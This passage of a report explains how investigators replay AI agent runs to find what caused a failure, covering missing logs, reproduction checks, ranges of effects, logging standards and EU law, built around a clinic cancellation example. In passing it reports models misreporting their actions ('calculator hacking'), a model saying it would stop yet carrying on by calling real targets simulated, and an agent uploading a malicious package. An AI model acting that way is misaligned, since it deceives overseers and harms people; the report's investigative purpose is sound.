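The error in the effect is zero only when both rates change by the same amount. For example, the real prompt might raise cancellations from 60% to 70% when the letter has expired and from 20% to 30% when it is valid. A replay without that prompt would get both rates wrong but still measure the 40-point effect correctly.

Exact resupply means restoring the same text in the same place and the same role. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that moved wrong claims, word for word, between the model's own thought and messages from users, tools or memory. Moving the claims changed the rate at which the model explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. The model may therefore respond differently even to a perfect copy of its reasoning if the investigator has to put it in a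 user's message.

If a missing piece could have caused the action or changed the effect, and nobody can recover it, the investigator needs to run a replay with each of several plausible versions. If there are no credible versions to try, the replay can't answer the question being investigated.

### How each gap affects three kinds of conclusion

| Missing piece | What would the model do next? | Did the stated reason matter? | How would the whole run have ended? |
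|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning | Boundable | Invalidating | Boundable |
| Reasoning at the decision itself | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| System prompt | Boundable | Boundable | Invalidating |
| Tool results already seen | Boundable | Boundable | Boundable |
| Environment after the branch point | Harmless | Harmless | Invalidating |

"Boundable" means that the investigator can try several substitutes and report how much the result changes, though the range may be too wide to be useful. "Invalidating" means that trying substitutes is unlikely to make the conclusion reliable. The table assumes that nobody can supply an exact copy of the missing piece, and its first two questions concern only the agent's next action.

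An investigator can bound the effect of missing earlier reasoning if they only want to know what the model would do next. They can have the model generate, say, 40 new versions of the reasoning that fit the logged steps, then resample the next action many times from each. If every version leads to a cancellation in more than 90% of samples, losing the original hardly matters. If half the versions lead to a cancellation in 5% of samples and the other half in 95%, the average of 50% doesn't describe any of them. If the environment is available, the investigator can also continue the same 40 versions to the end of the run to see how much the endings vary.

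The stated reason is harder to test because the agent probably discussed it in the lost reasoning. As with the comment about the unused machine, the investigator can instead branch the run before the agent read the letter and measure the letter's total effect.

Missing reasoning at the decision doesn't invalidate a replay, because the model writes that reasoning after the branch point and resampling averages over it. However, the investigator can't learn whether this run followed an unusual line of thought.

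An investigator can often bound the effect of a missing system prompt on a single decision by listing the rules that might bear on it. They can hardly do the same for the rest of the run. For example, the prompt might tell the agent to call a human before contacting a patient a second time, and an investigator reconstructing the rules on cancellation would not think to include that.

Missing tool results usually concern particular records, so the investigator can list what they might have contained. If the log omits the reply to "has the patient confirmed?", the investigator can try each of the few possible answers, keeping it in the context to the end of the run. This doesn't work when the missing result contained the agent's stated reason. If the agent cited a letter and nobody knows what it said, the investigator has nothing specific to edit and can't support a conclusion about the letter.

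The environment at the time of the replay can't affect an action the agent takes before reading anything from it, but it can change how the run ends. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Wikipedia's server answered a request normally the first time but refused it during the replay because there had been too many requests. Editing the transcript can also produce a history and an environment that couldn't have occurred together. If the agent deleted a record by mistake and the investigator removes the deletion from the history without restoring the record in the database, the replayed agent finds the record missing and nothing in its history explains why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend either branching before the event or changing the history and the state together.

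### The reproduction check and its two errors

Before editing anything, the investigator runs the reproduction check, which counts how often the model repeats the logged action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every replay study to publish a measured agreement rate of this kind, which they call a replay certificate. None of the earlier methods they reviewed came with one. Shah's software, for instance, reports an action-match rate, but the paper gives no figure for it.

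A wrong reconstruction can pass the check, as one did in the refund example, where the replay lacked the rule against refunds. Errors can also offset each other. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, separated the sources of error in OpenAI's replays and found that two of them could partly cancel.

Replays that agree with one another can still differ from the original run, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, restored each state five times, and had a fixed program, rather than a language model, continue from each copy. Copies of the same state always produced the same continuation, but it differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.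 The saved states lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every continuation matched the original. The final scores had been identical throughout, so checking only the scores would have missed the problem.

The pass rate also depends on what the investigator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They ran the code once with the reconstructed settings and once with the random number generator reset before every step.

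| What had to match | Passed with the reconstructed settings | Passed with the generator reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and final verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and final verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Final verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the strict failures came from differences in the text of login tokens. These differences hardly affected the recorded code, but a live model reads that text and might react to it.

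In one run, even the strictest comparison missed a difference in login details that neither the printed output nor the database had shown. Both replays passed the comparison, and Liu and Lu then continued each one with the same extra program, which logged out and tried to use an earlier login token. In one replay the token still worked and the program added a playlist, but in the other the server rejected the token.

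The opposite error is to reject a correct reconstruction because the action doesn't recur. If the action's true rate is 2%, the chance that it never appears in 100 perfect replays is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The investigator would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Investigations tend to start with strange actions, so this will happen often.

Replaying other steps of the same log can help an investigator tell a rare action from a bad reconstruction. Anthropic's research model seldom repeated its decision to stop when that step was replayed. But in 75% of replays of an earlier step, it again concluded that the internet it had reached was a simulation. The low rate of stopping is therefore more likely to reflect an unusual decision than a defective log.

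To make this comparison more formal, an investigator can resample the action at each of 20 ordinary steps. They call the logged action surprising if it falls among the model's least likely actions, which together make up no more than 5% of its behaviour. With the right context, about one step in 20 should be surprising. Four or more would be surprising less than 2% of the time, so that many would suggest that something is missing. The count has to exclude the disputed action, because the investigator picked it for being unusual.

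Luan and colleagues had teams of AI agents attempt web tasks, collected 536 failures and tried to reproduce each one three times, with the model's temperature at zero. Full reruns produced the same failure in 68% of attempts, compared with 81% for replays that restored and verified each recorded step before the failure. The replays' advantage grew from about 10 percentage points with two or three restored steps to 26 points with nine or more. Only 52% of failures recurred in all three replays. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and its confirmed mistakes in an audit were all missed matches, so the true rates are probably a little higher.

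### Several reconstructions and a range

In the clinic case, the investigator finds three candidates for the missing system prompt: the software supplier's template, a draft in an old email, and a version a former employee remembers. The remembered version has a rule to cancel unconfirmed appointments, and this patient hadn't confirmed. The investigator replays the decision under each prompt, first with the expired letter and then with a valid one.

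| System prompt in the replay | Cancels, letter expired | Cancels, letter valid | Drop with a valid letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's template | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Draft from the email | 62% | 24% | 38 points |
| Version the employee remembers | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

The stated reason is not established, because the expired letter made a large difference under two of the prompts and almost none under the third. The average, about 28 points, would be misleading because it isn't close to the result under any prompt. The investigator should report the range, 2 to 45 points, and list the prompts. With 400 runs per arm, sampling error widens that range to roughly −1 to 51.

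The reproduction check barely helps to choose between the remembered version and the template, because the logged cancellation is only about 1.4 times (97/70) as likely under the remembered version. Other patients' records can provide stronger evidence. If the agent also cancelled for an unconfirmed patient whose letter was valid, that cancellation is 3.8 times (95/25) as likely under the remembered version. Three such patients would favour it by a factor of about 55, assuming that the same prompt and similar rates applied to all of them.

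Statisticians call this approach partial identification. When the data can't determine a single value, they report every value that fits the data and the assumptions. The economist Charles Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) shows that, without assumptions, the bounds on a treatment's average effect on a yes-or-no outcome are always 100 percentage points apart and always include zero. A replay with no restriction on the system prompt has a similar problem. If the prompt tells the agent to cancel everything, the letter has no effect, but if it tells the agent to cancel only when a letter has expired, the effect is 100 percentage points. The range becomes informative only when evidence rules out some prompts, and the conclusion is then only as reliable as that evidence.

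Sensitivity analysis estimates how large a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the objection that some unknown trait made people both smoke and develop cancer. They showed that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers and the trait explained all of it, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and no known trait came close to that ratio.

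No equally neat formula exists for prompts, but the investigator can look for the most ordinary instruction that makes the effect disappear. At the clinic, a single sentence about unconfirmed appointments does this, and many clinics might use one, so the 45-point result is fragile. The result would be much more robust if only a bizarre instruction, such as an order to cancel this particular patient's appointment, could remove the effect.

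Both methods leave room for manipulation. Someone who wants to clear the clinic can leave out the inconvenient prompt, and someone who wants an inconclusive result can keep adding far-fetched ones. Investigators can make both harder by writing down the candidate prompts, and the reasons for including them, before running any replays.

### Withholding known pieces and comparing simulators

A range of effects covers only the candidate reconstructions someone thought of. To find out how far off such reconstructions usually are, the investigator can take complete logs from similar runs, hide a piece, reconstruct it as they would in the real case, and compare the effect measured with the reconstruction to the effect measured with the original.

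Suppose the clinic's supplier has 50 complete logs. The investigator replaces each system prompt with the template and finds an error under 10 points in 45 logs and over 40 points in five. A 45-point effect measured with the template is then probably within 10 points of the true effect, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of being off by more than 40. This assumes that the clinic resembles the supplier's other customers, but an agent that caused a complaint may well have had unusual instructions.

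Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how withholding information affects the reading of logs rather than replays. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records, had experts label the decisive step in each, and measured how often a language model could find it.

| What the model could read | Decisive step found |
|---|---|
| The complete record | 30% |
| No metadata, such as the agents' prompts and tools | 23% |
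| No inputs to each step | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 17% |

Missing inputs did more damage than missing metadata. Losing both was only slightly worse than losing the inputs alone, so the damage from separate gaps isn't additive.

OpenAI had an even better standard of comparison, its models' behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues had a newer model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations, to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Later they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again and compared the results with what it had really done. The model and the type of conversation were the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the replay environment, which caused most of the largest forecast errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a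 search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect that their software generated responses differently from the live product.

They also compared a language model's grading of the responses with and without access to the hidden reasoning. Forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on public conversations were off by a factor of 2.5 on average with access and 3.1 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

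If the replay needs simulated tool results, the investigator can run it with several simulators. Williams and colleagues built one for coding agents and had a model judge which of two endings was real and which was simulated. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge guessing at random would be wrong 50% of the time, so the simulated results looked real. But a realistic result can still be wrong. If the simulator refuses access that the real database would have granted, the agent may do something it would not otherwise have done.

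Simulators built on the same model may share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Restored copies also agreed with each other while all differing from the live run. Comparing simulators that fail in different ways is more informative. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) first looks for the agent's exact call among recorded ones, then has a model look for a call with the same meaning. If it finds neither, it returns an error instead of inventing a result. An investigator could run the clinic's agent several times with a simulator like this and several times with one that invents an answer to every query. If the patient loses the appointment in nearly every run with both, invented data probably isn't the reason. The simulator that returns errors also biases the replay, because an agent that departs from the record meets more errors than it would have in reality. In *Firefly*'s failed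 runs, 67% of calls differed substantially from the reference calls.

The investigator can also set the unknown facts deliberately. For example, the calendar could have free slots the next day in one simulator and be full for months in another. If the agent rebooks the patient only in the first, how the run ends depends on the calendar, and the investigator knows to look for the calendar record.

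### How well replay finds the cause of a failure

Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that use replay to find the step that made an agent fail. Their accuracy is hard to judge because there is rarely an independent record of the true cause.

The usual standard is a human label. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the study behind the Who&When benchmark, had language models read logs and name the decisive step. All of its methods beat random guessing, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) quotes step accuracies of only 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts. Accuracy rose slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, when Chen and colleagues let their system test its guess by replaying the run from the suspected step.

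Naagarajan and Streif give a reason to distrust such scores. On the labels they examined, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. They then used replay to look for decisive steps in 596 failed customer service runs. A step counted as decisive if it changed the database so that the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs, or 11%, had one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the job. On the 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance. An investigator who assumes every failure has one decisive step will often be looking for a step that doesn't exist.

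Some researchers avoid labels by checking whether a correction fixes the run. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) changes one step at a time to find the smallest repair that works. *AgenTracer* (2025) corrects failed runs and plants errors in successful ones, producing more than 2,000 labelled examples for training a model to find mistakes. A successful repair is useful to a developer, but it doesn't prove that the repaired step was the original cause, since a later step can often make up for an earlier mistake.

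A repaired run may also have succeeded by luck. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. Rerunning failed runs in full up to three times, without any guidance, fixed 6.9% of them. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents never found the data, but in one rerun the agent answered 30%, admitted that this was based on general weather patterns, and passed because 30% was correct. A single intervention at a suspicious step fixed 20.2% of failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step. The intervention at the suspicious step also gave the agent specific advice, so the gain doesn't come only from finding the right step.

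Canale and Soulis use placebo runs to subtract recoveries that happen by chance. Their best result, from Grok 4.7, was a gain of 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. They had kept only failures that rarely recovered when restarted from one early checkpoint (on average, 3.5% of the time). When restarted from random steps with no correction, the same runs recovered 27.7% of the time, so a baseline from one branch point can't be used for another.

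Averages like these are a poor guide to a single incident. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Its average score fell only slightly, from 37.1 to 33.5 points, but the measured benefit for an individual failure changed by an average of 21 points. An investigator explaining a single failure should repeat the diagnosis as well as the replay.

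### A rough replay or the agent's own explanation

Even an imperfect replay can contradict the agent's explanation about the letter, so the clinic's investigator has a reason to run one rather than accept that explanation. Models' accounts of their own conduct are unreliable. In 225 of 300 answers, Anthropic's research model said it wouldn't proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those 225 cases it carried on with its task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it did. The transcript may also contain no explanation. Depending on the model, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which models attacked.

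Reading many transcripts doesn't solve this, because patterns in them can come from how someone selected the cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at a safety benchmark in which 84.6% of the tasks delivered harmful text through an online service rather than a local file. Text from online services was involved in 84.9% of the agents' unsafe actions, almost the same share, so that figure doesn't show that online services are more dangerous. A replay that changed only the route would test directly whether it affects the agents' behavior.

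The argument against rough replays is that they look more reliable than they are. People know that an agent's explanation may be wrong, but a figure such as "45 points, plus or minus 6" looks like a measurement. A manager or a judge may not realise that the margin leaves out the missing prompt, the choice of branch point and the grader's mistakes. Investigators may also use replays in place of better evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues ran many replays and still call the model's reasoning crucial to understanding their incident at all.

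The risk of false precision comes mostly from how results are reported, and giving a range removes much of it. The risk doesn't justify relying on the agent's own account instead, which is subject to the same gaps and has no margin of error. In the clinic case, an investigator could defensibly report that a valid letter lowers the chance of cancellation by 2 to 45 percentage points, depending on which of three prompts was in force, and that the records of other unconfirmed patients could narrow this range.

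## What would have to be recorded or disclosed for a replay to be possible?

The clinic's investigator had to try three system prompts because nobody had saved the request that the scheduling software sent to the model just before the cancellation. With that request, the investigator would have had one estimate, with its sampling error, instead of a range of 2 to 45 points. The software could have saved the request automatically during the run, but nobody can reconstruct it with certainty now.

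### The minimum record

A later replay needs five things from each step of a run:

1. The exact request sent to the model, after the software has filled in its templates and added any tool definitions, reminders and memory.
2. The model's version and settings, including reasoning effort.
3. Any encrypted reasoning and compaction items, unaltered and in their original order.
4. The full tool results, in the form in which the model received them.
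5. A snapshot or version number for anything that can change, and the time of the step.

The first four items on the list are enough to resample the next action. The fifth is also needed when the replayed agent makes new tool calls. No single party can record all five.

| Part of the record | What the operator can save | What the model's provider can save |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What its software sent | The final prompt, with any text the provider added |
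| Model and settings | The settings it asked for and the model name in the response | The exact version, and any experiment that included the account |
| Reasoning | The encrypted block | The readable text |
| Compaction | The encrypted item, or a summary its own software wrote | The contents of the encrypted item |
| Tool results | Results from its own tools | Results from hosted tools |
| Changeable state | Its own files and databases | The data behind hosted tools |

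The operator is in the best position to make a replay possible, because users can save only their side of the conversation, and site owners and public archives hold most old versions of web pages. The operator can do most of what is needed without anyone's permission.

A version number is useful only while someone keeps the version it refers to. The ID of a code revision can usually still retrieve the code years later, because the repository stores every revision. A note that the agent read the orders database at 2:14 pm is useful for recovering the data only until that day's backups expire, so after an incident the operator should save the log and stop routine deletion of backups.

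Compaction items don't always contain everything a replay needs. If the operator changed the reasoning effort during the run, OpenAI returns an update with the current setting directly after an automatic compaction item, and a replay that omits this update may run at the wrong effort. When the operator's software triggers compaction itself, the item leaves out tool definitions added earlier in the run, so the log has to record them separately. For tools on a remote server, an automatic compaction item keeps the server's label, but the customer has to supply the server's address and credentials again.

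### What logging software captures by default

Many developers use standard monitoring software rather than designing a log for their agent. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such software. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to AI models, recommends recording the name of the model that responded, the number of tokens and sampling settings such as temperature. Developers have to opt in to recording system instructions, messages, model outputs, and tool definitions, arguments and results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also makes system instructions optional in records of an agent's run.

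With these defaults, the refund agent's log would include the call to the payment tool, the number of tokens used and the temperature. The investigator couldn't replay any step, because the customer's message, the operator's rules and the amount paid would be missing.

OpenTelemetry's reasons for the defaults are storage costs, regulation and the need to give some people access to technical data and others access to user data. For live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the monitoring data. This also suits a replay, since an investigator can follow the reference to the full text.

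Opting in may still leave gaps. The software may shorten long messages. For a document search, the convention specifies each document's ID and relevance score, so the investigator would still have to find the text. The general list of settings has no field for reasoning effort. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of their records, and with a 10% sample, nine incidents in ten would go unrecorded. OpenTelemetry's design for separate storage avoids this problem because the software should pass on the content even if the monitoring record is not sampled.

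### Draft formats for agent records

Several draft proposals for more complete records are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Developers don't have to follow these drafts. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing auditing tools often capture isolated system events.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), the draft most relevant to replay, defines a reasoning entry with one field for readable text and an optional one for encrypted content. The readable field may be empty, which matches what Anthropic and OpenAI often return. The format also has entries for tool calls and their results, and a field for the exact revision of the code the agent was working on.

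A record could follow this format and still be inadequate for a replay. The draft puts user and system input under the same type of entry, so the investigator might not know which text was the system prompt, and moving the same words to a different role can change how a model responds. The standard description of the model includes its name and provider but not its temperature or reasoning effort. Developers may add their own fields, so whether a record supports a replay depends on what they chose to add.

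The draft also lets the operator sign the record cryptographically, so that an investigator can detect later changes. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes linking each entry to the previous one with a hash, a short code calculated from the data, so that editing an old entry breaks the chain. Neither method shows whether the original record was complete. The mandatory fields in Sharif's format cover the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a level of trust, which would be useful for an audit but far too little for a replay.

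### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for recruitment and credit scoring. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. Under *Article 12* (European Commission), high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation.

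These provisions don't mention raw reasoning, system prompts or the state of the environment. A regulator could argue that a changed system prompt is an event relevant to a substantial modification, or that a tool result is relevant to identifying a risk. But an operator could log only the time and type of each action and argue that this was enough. The Act is more specific only for certain biometric identification systems. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* summarises those requirements as the time of use, the database the system checked, the data that matched and the person who verified the result. Even for these systems, the Act doesn't require the log to include a copy of the database.

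Articles 19 and 26 cover log retention. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. In the clinic case, these would be the software supplier and the clinic. The company behind the language model might be neither, although only it could read the reasoning. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide, providers have to keep the logs they control, and deployers have to keep theirs for at least six months. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele list the same minimum for providers under Article 19, with longer periods for financial services.

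None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

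Many of the other things a replay needs will not last six months. By then OpenAI will have deleted responses stored under its default setting, and a database host such as Railway will have only monthly backups. A clinic could therefore comply with the retention rule and still have a log that nobody can replay.

Some industry rules and technical standards come closer to what a replay needs. A survey by Birkholz and colleagues lists a 2025 specification from the European standards body ETSI that calls for a log of changes to system prompts. Such a log would help an investigator find the version in force on the day of an incident, if it included the wording and the time each change went live. Guidance from the payment card industry goes further and recommends logs "sufficient to audit the prompt inputs and reasoning process". An operator whose provider returns only encrypted reasoning can store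 it but can't audit it.

### Access without publication

Others need more than a published transcript to replay a run. Anthropic released the full run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so that others could build on its analysis. But the model had run without its usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. An outsider who tried to continue the run through a public interface could get a refusal from a safeguard rather than from the model itself. Customers also can't replace a Claude model's original reasoning with readable text.

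For the incident at UK AISI, the two organisations arranged tiered access to the transcripts. A few researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could see versions without the sensitive information. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the unredacted versions.

Redacted transcripts are safer to share and often good enough for reading, but redaction changes the context used in a replay. For example, Anthropic's research model never stopped in replays that gave the real company a fictitious name, so a reviewer with only a redacted version of that run would have missed the stopping behaviour. If privacy rules out sharing the original text, people with full access could replay both versions and report how much the rates of stopping differ.

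AISI also had the full reasoning of every model it analysed, including OpenAI's, and ran the models with cyber safeguards off. So providers can give an outside body direct access to hidden reasoning without giving it to customers in general. But AISI is a government institute that tests these companies' models, and a patient or a small clinic has much less leverage to get the same access.

Both organisations also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AISI is sharing its transcripts and relevant access with METR for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement with METR for its own incidents covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but the formal terms require both sides to agree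 to an extension.

Outside reviewers should be able to see transcripts beyond the known incidents, because the company may not have found every incident. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Its staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and found the fourth incident in the missed set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Preparing for an outside review can therefore improve the evidence before the reviewers read any of it, because someone has to check that the files are complete.

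### Replays run by the provider

A provider could also run the replay on an investigator's behalf. In the clinic case, the investigator would send the logged request with its encrypted reasoning, an edited version in which the letter is still valid, the number of runs and a definition of what counts as a cancellation. The provider would run both versions and return the number of cancellations for each. The reasoning would stay hidden from the investigator, but the model would have it in both versions.

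The provider could run some experiments that outsiders can't. Recent hosted models reject or drop earlier reasoning when a customer edits the text before it, but the provider could switch that check off for an investigation. It could also include any text it added to the original prompt, and use a model it no longer sells if it kept a copy.

In return, the investigator would have to trust the provider on several points:

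- It used the same model, settings and context as in the original run.
- It reported every run and didn't repeat the experiment until it liked the result.
- It counted the actions correctly, if a language model graded them.
- Any simulated tool results were reasonable.
- It disclosed other runs that might contradict its explanation.

The provider also has an interest in the answer. If the clinic's prompt caused the cancellation, the clinic is likely to get the blame, whereas an unexplained cancellation reflects badly on the model. Even a provider acting in good faith may make a claim it later withdraws, as Anthropic did with its July claim about what its models had believed. A provider may also disclose very little, as xAI did when it blamed three passages for Grok's July 2025 posts without publishing any rates.

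An investigator can verify part of the work. They can set the edits and the number of runs in advance, ask for the agent's visible output from every run, and count the results themselves. They can also submit the same edit twice under different labels. If the agent cancels about 70% of the time, the cancellation rates in two batches of 100 runs should differ by less than about 13 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. A much larger gap would suggest careless or invented figures.

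Duplicates wouldn't reveal a context that was wrong in the same way every time. To make that error detectable, the provider could save a hash of the complete prompt during the original run and give it to the operator with the response. An independent reviewer could later check whether the replay's prompt produced the same hash, without either company having to publish the text. The provider would have to set this up before anything goes wrong.

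### Objections to keeping and sharing the record

Storage cost is a concern if the software saves every request in full, because each request repeats everything before it. Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes of text. Saving all 200 requests takes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) kilobytes, or about 80 megabytes. If the software instead saves each item once, with a list of the items used at each step, the same run takes about 0.8 megabytes plus the lists. At 1,000 runs a day, six months of logs would take roughly 14 terabytes by the first method and 0.14 terabytes by the second. Screenshots and database snapshots take far more space, so an operator might keep those only for risky actions such as payments and deletions.

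Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their data. These contracts don't prevent a replay, because OpenAI's encrypted reasoning and compaction items both work with storage off. However, the operator then has the only copy.

Trade secrets are easier to protect in a replay run by the provider than in most other arrangements, because the operator's prompt has already passed through the provider's servers and the provider's hidden reasoning never leaves them. The investigator might not need to see the whole prompt. The provider could remove one sentence at a time and report how each removal changed the action, and the investigator could then ask the clinic to disclose only the sentences whose removal made a difference. If two rules each produce the same cancellation, removing only one of them would not prevent it, so the provider would also need to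 test removing some sentences in pairs.

Security is a stronger reason for restricting access. A complete log may contain passwords, access keys and details of a successful attack, and anyone who reads an agent's rules can look for ways around them. Removing credentials from a log usually has little effect on a replay of the next action, but the investigator should check this by comparing replays with and without them, since a model may behave differently when its input includes a password.

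Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because the agent often based its decision on personal details. The clinic's log would contain referral letters, and most of the patients who wrote or appear in them have no complaint to investigate. A related IETF draft combines an agent's internal record with the human conversation, and a proposal in IETF slides on that work is to remove a single reasoning entry that contains personal data and keep the rest. That protects the person, but anyone replaying the run would have to treat that piece of r, the earlier reasoning, as missing.

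A short retention period with an exception for complaints seems a reasonable compromise. The clinic could keep full records in separate, encrypted storage for six months, prohibit routine access, and keep the relevant ones longer when a patient objects to a decision. It would still lose the evidence if a patient first complained after six months, and some patients won't know by then that an agent made the decision.
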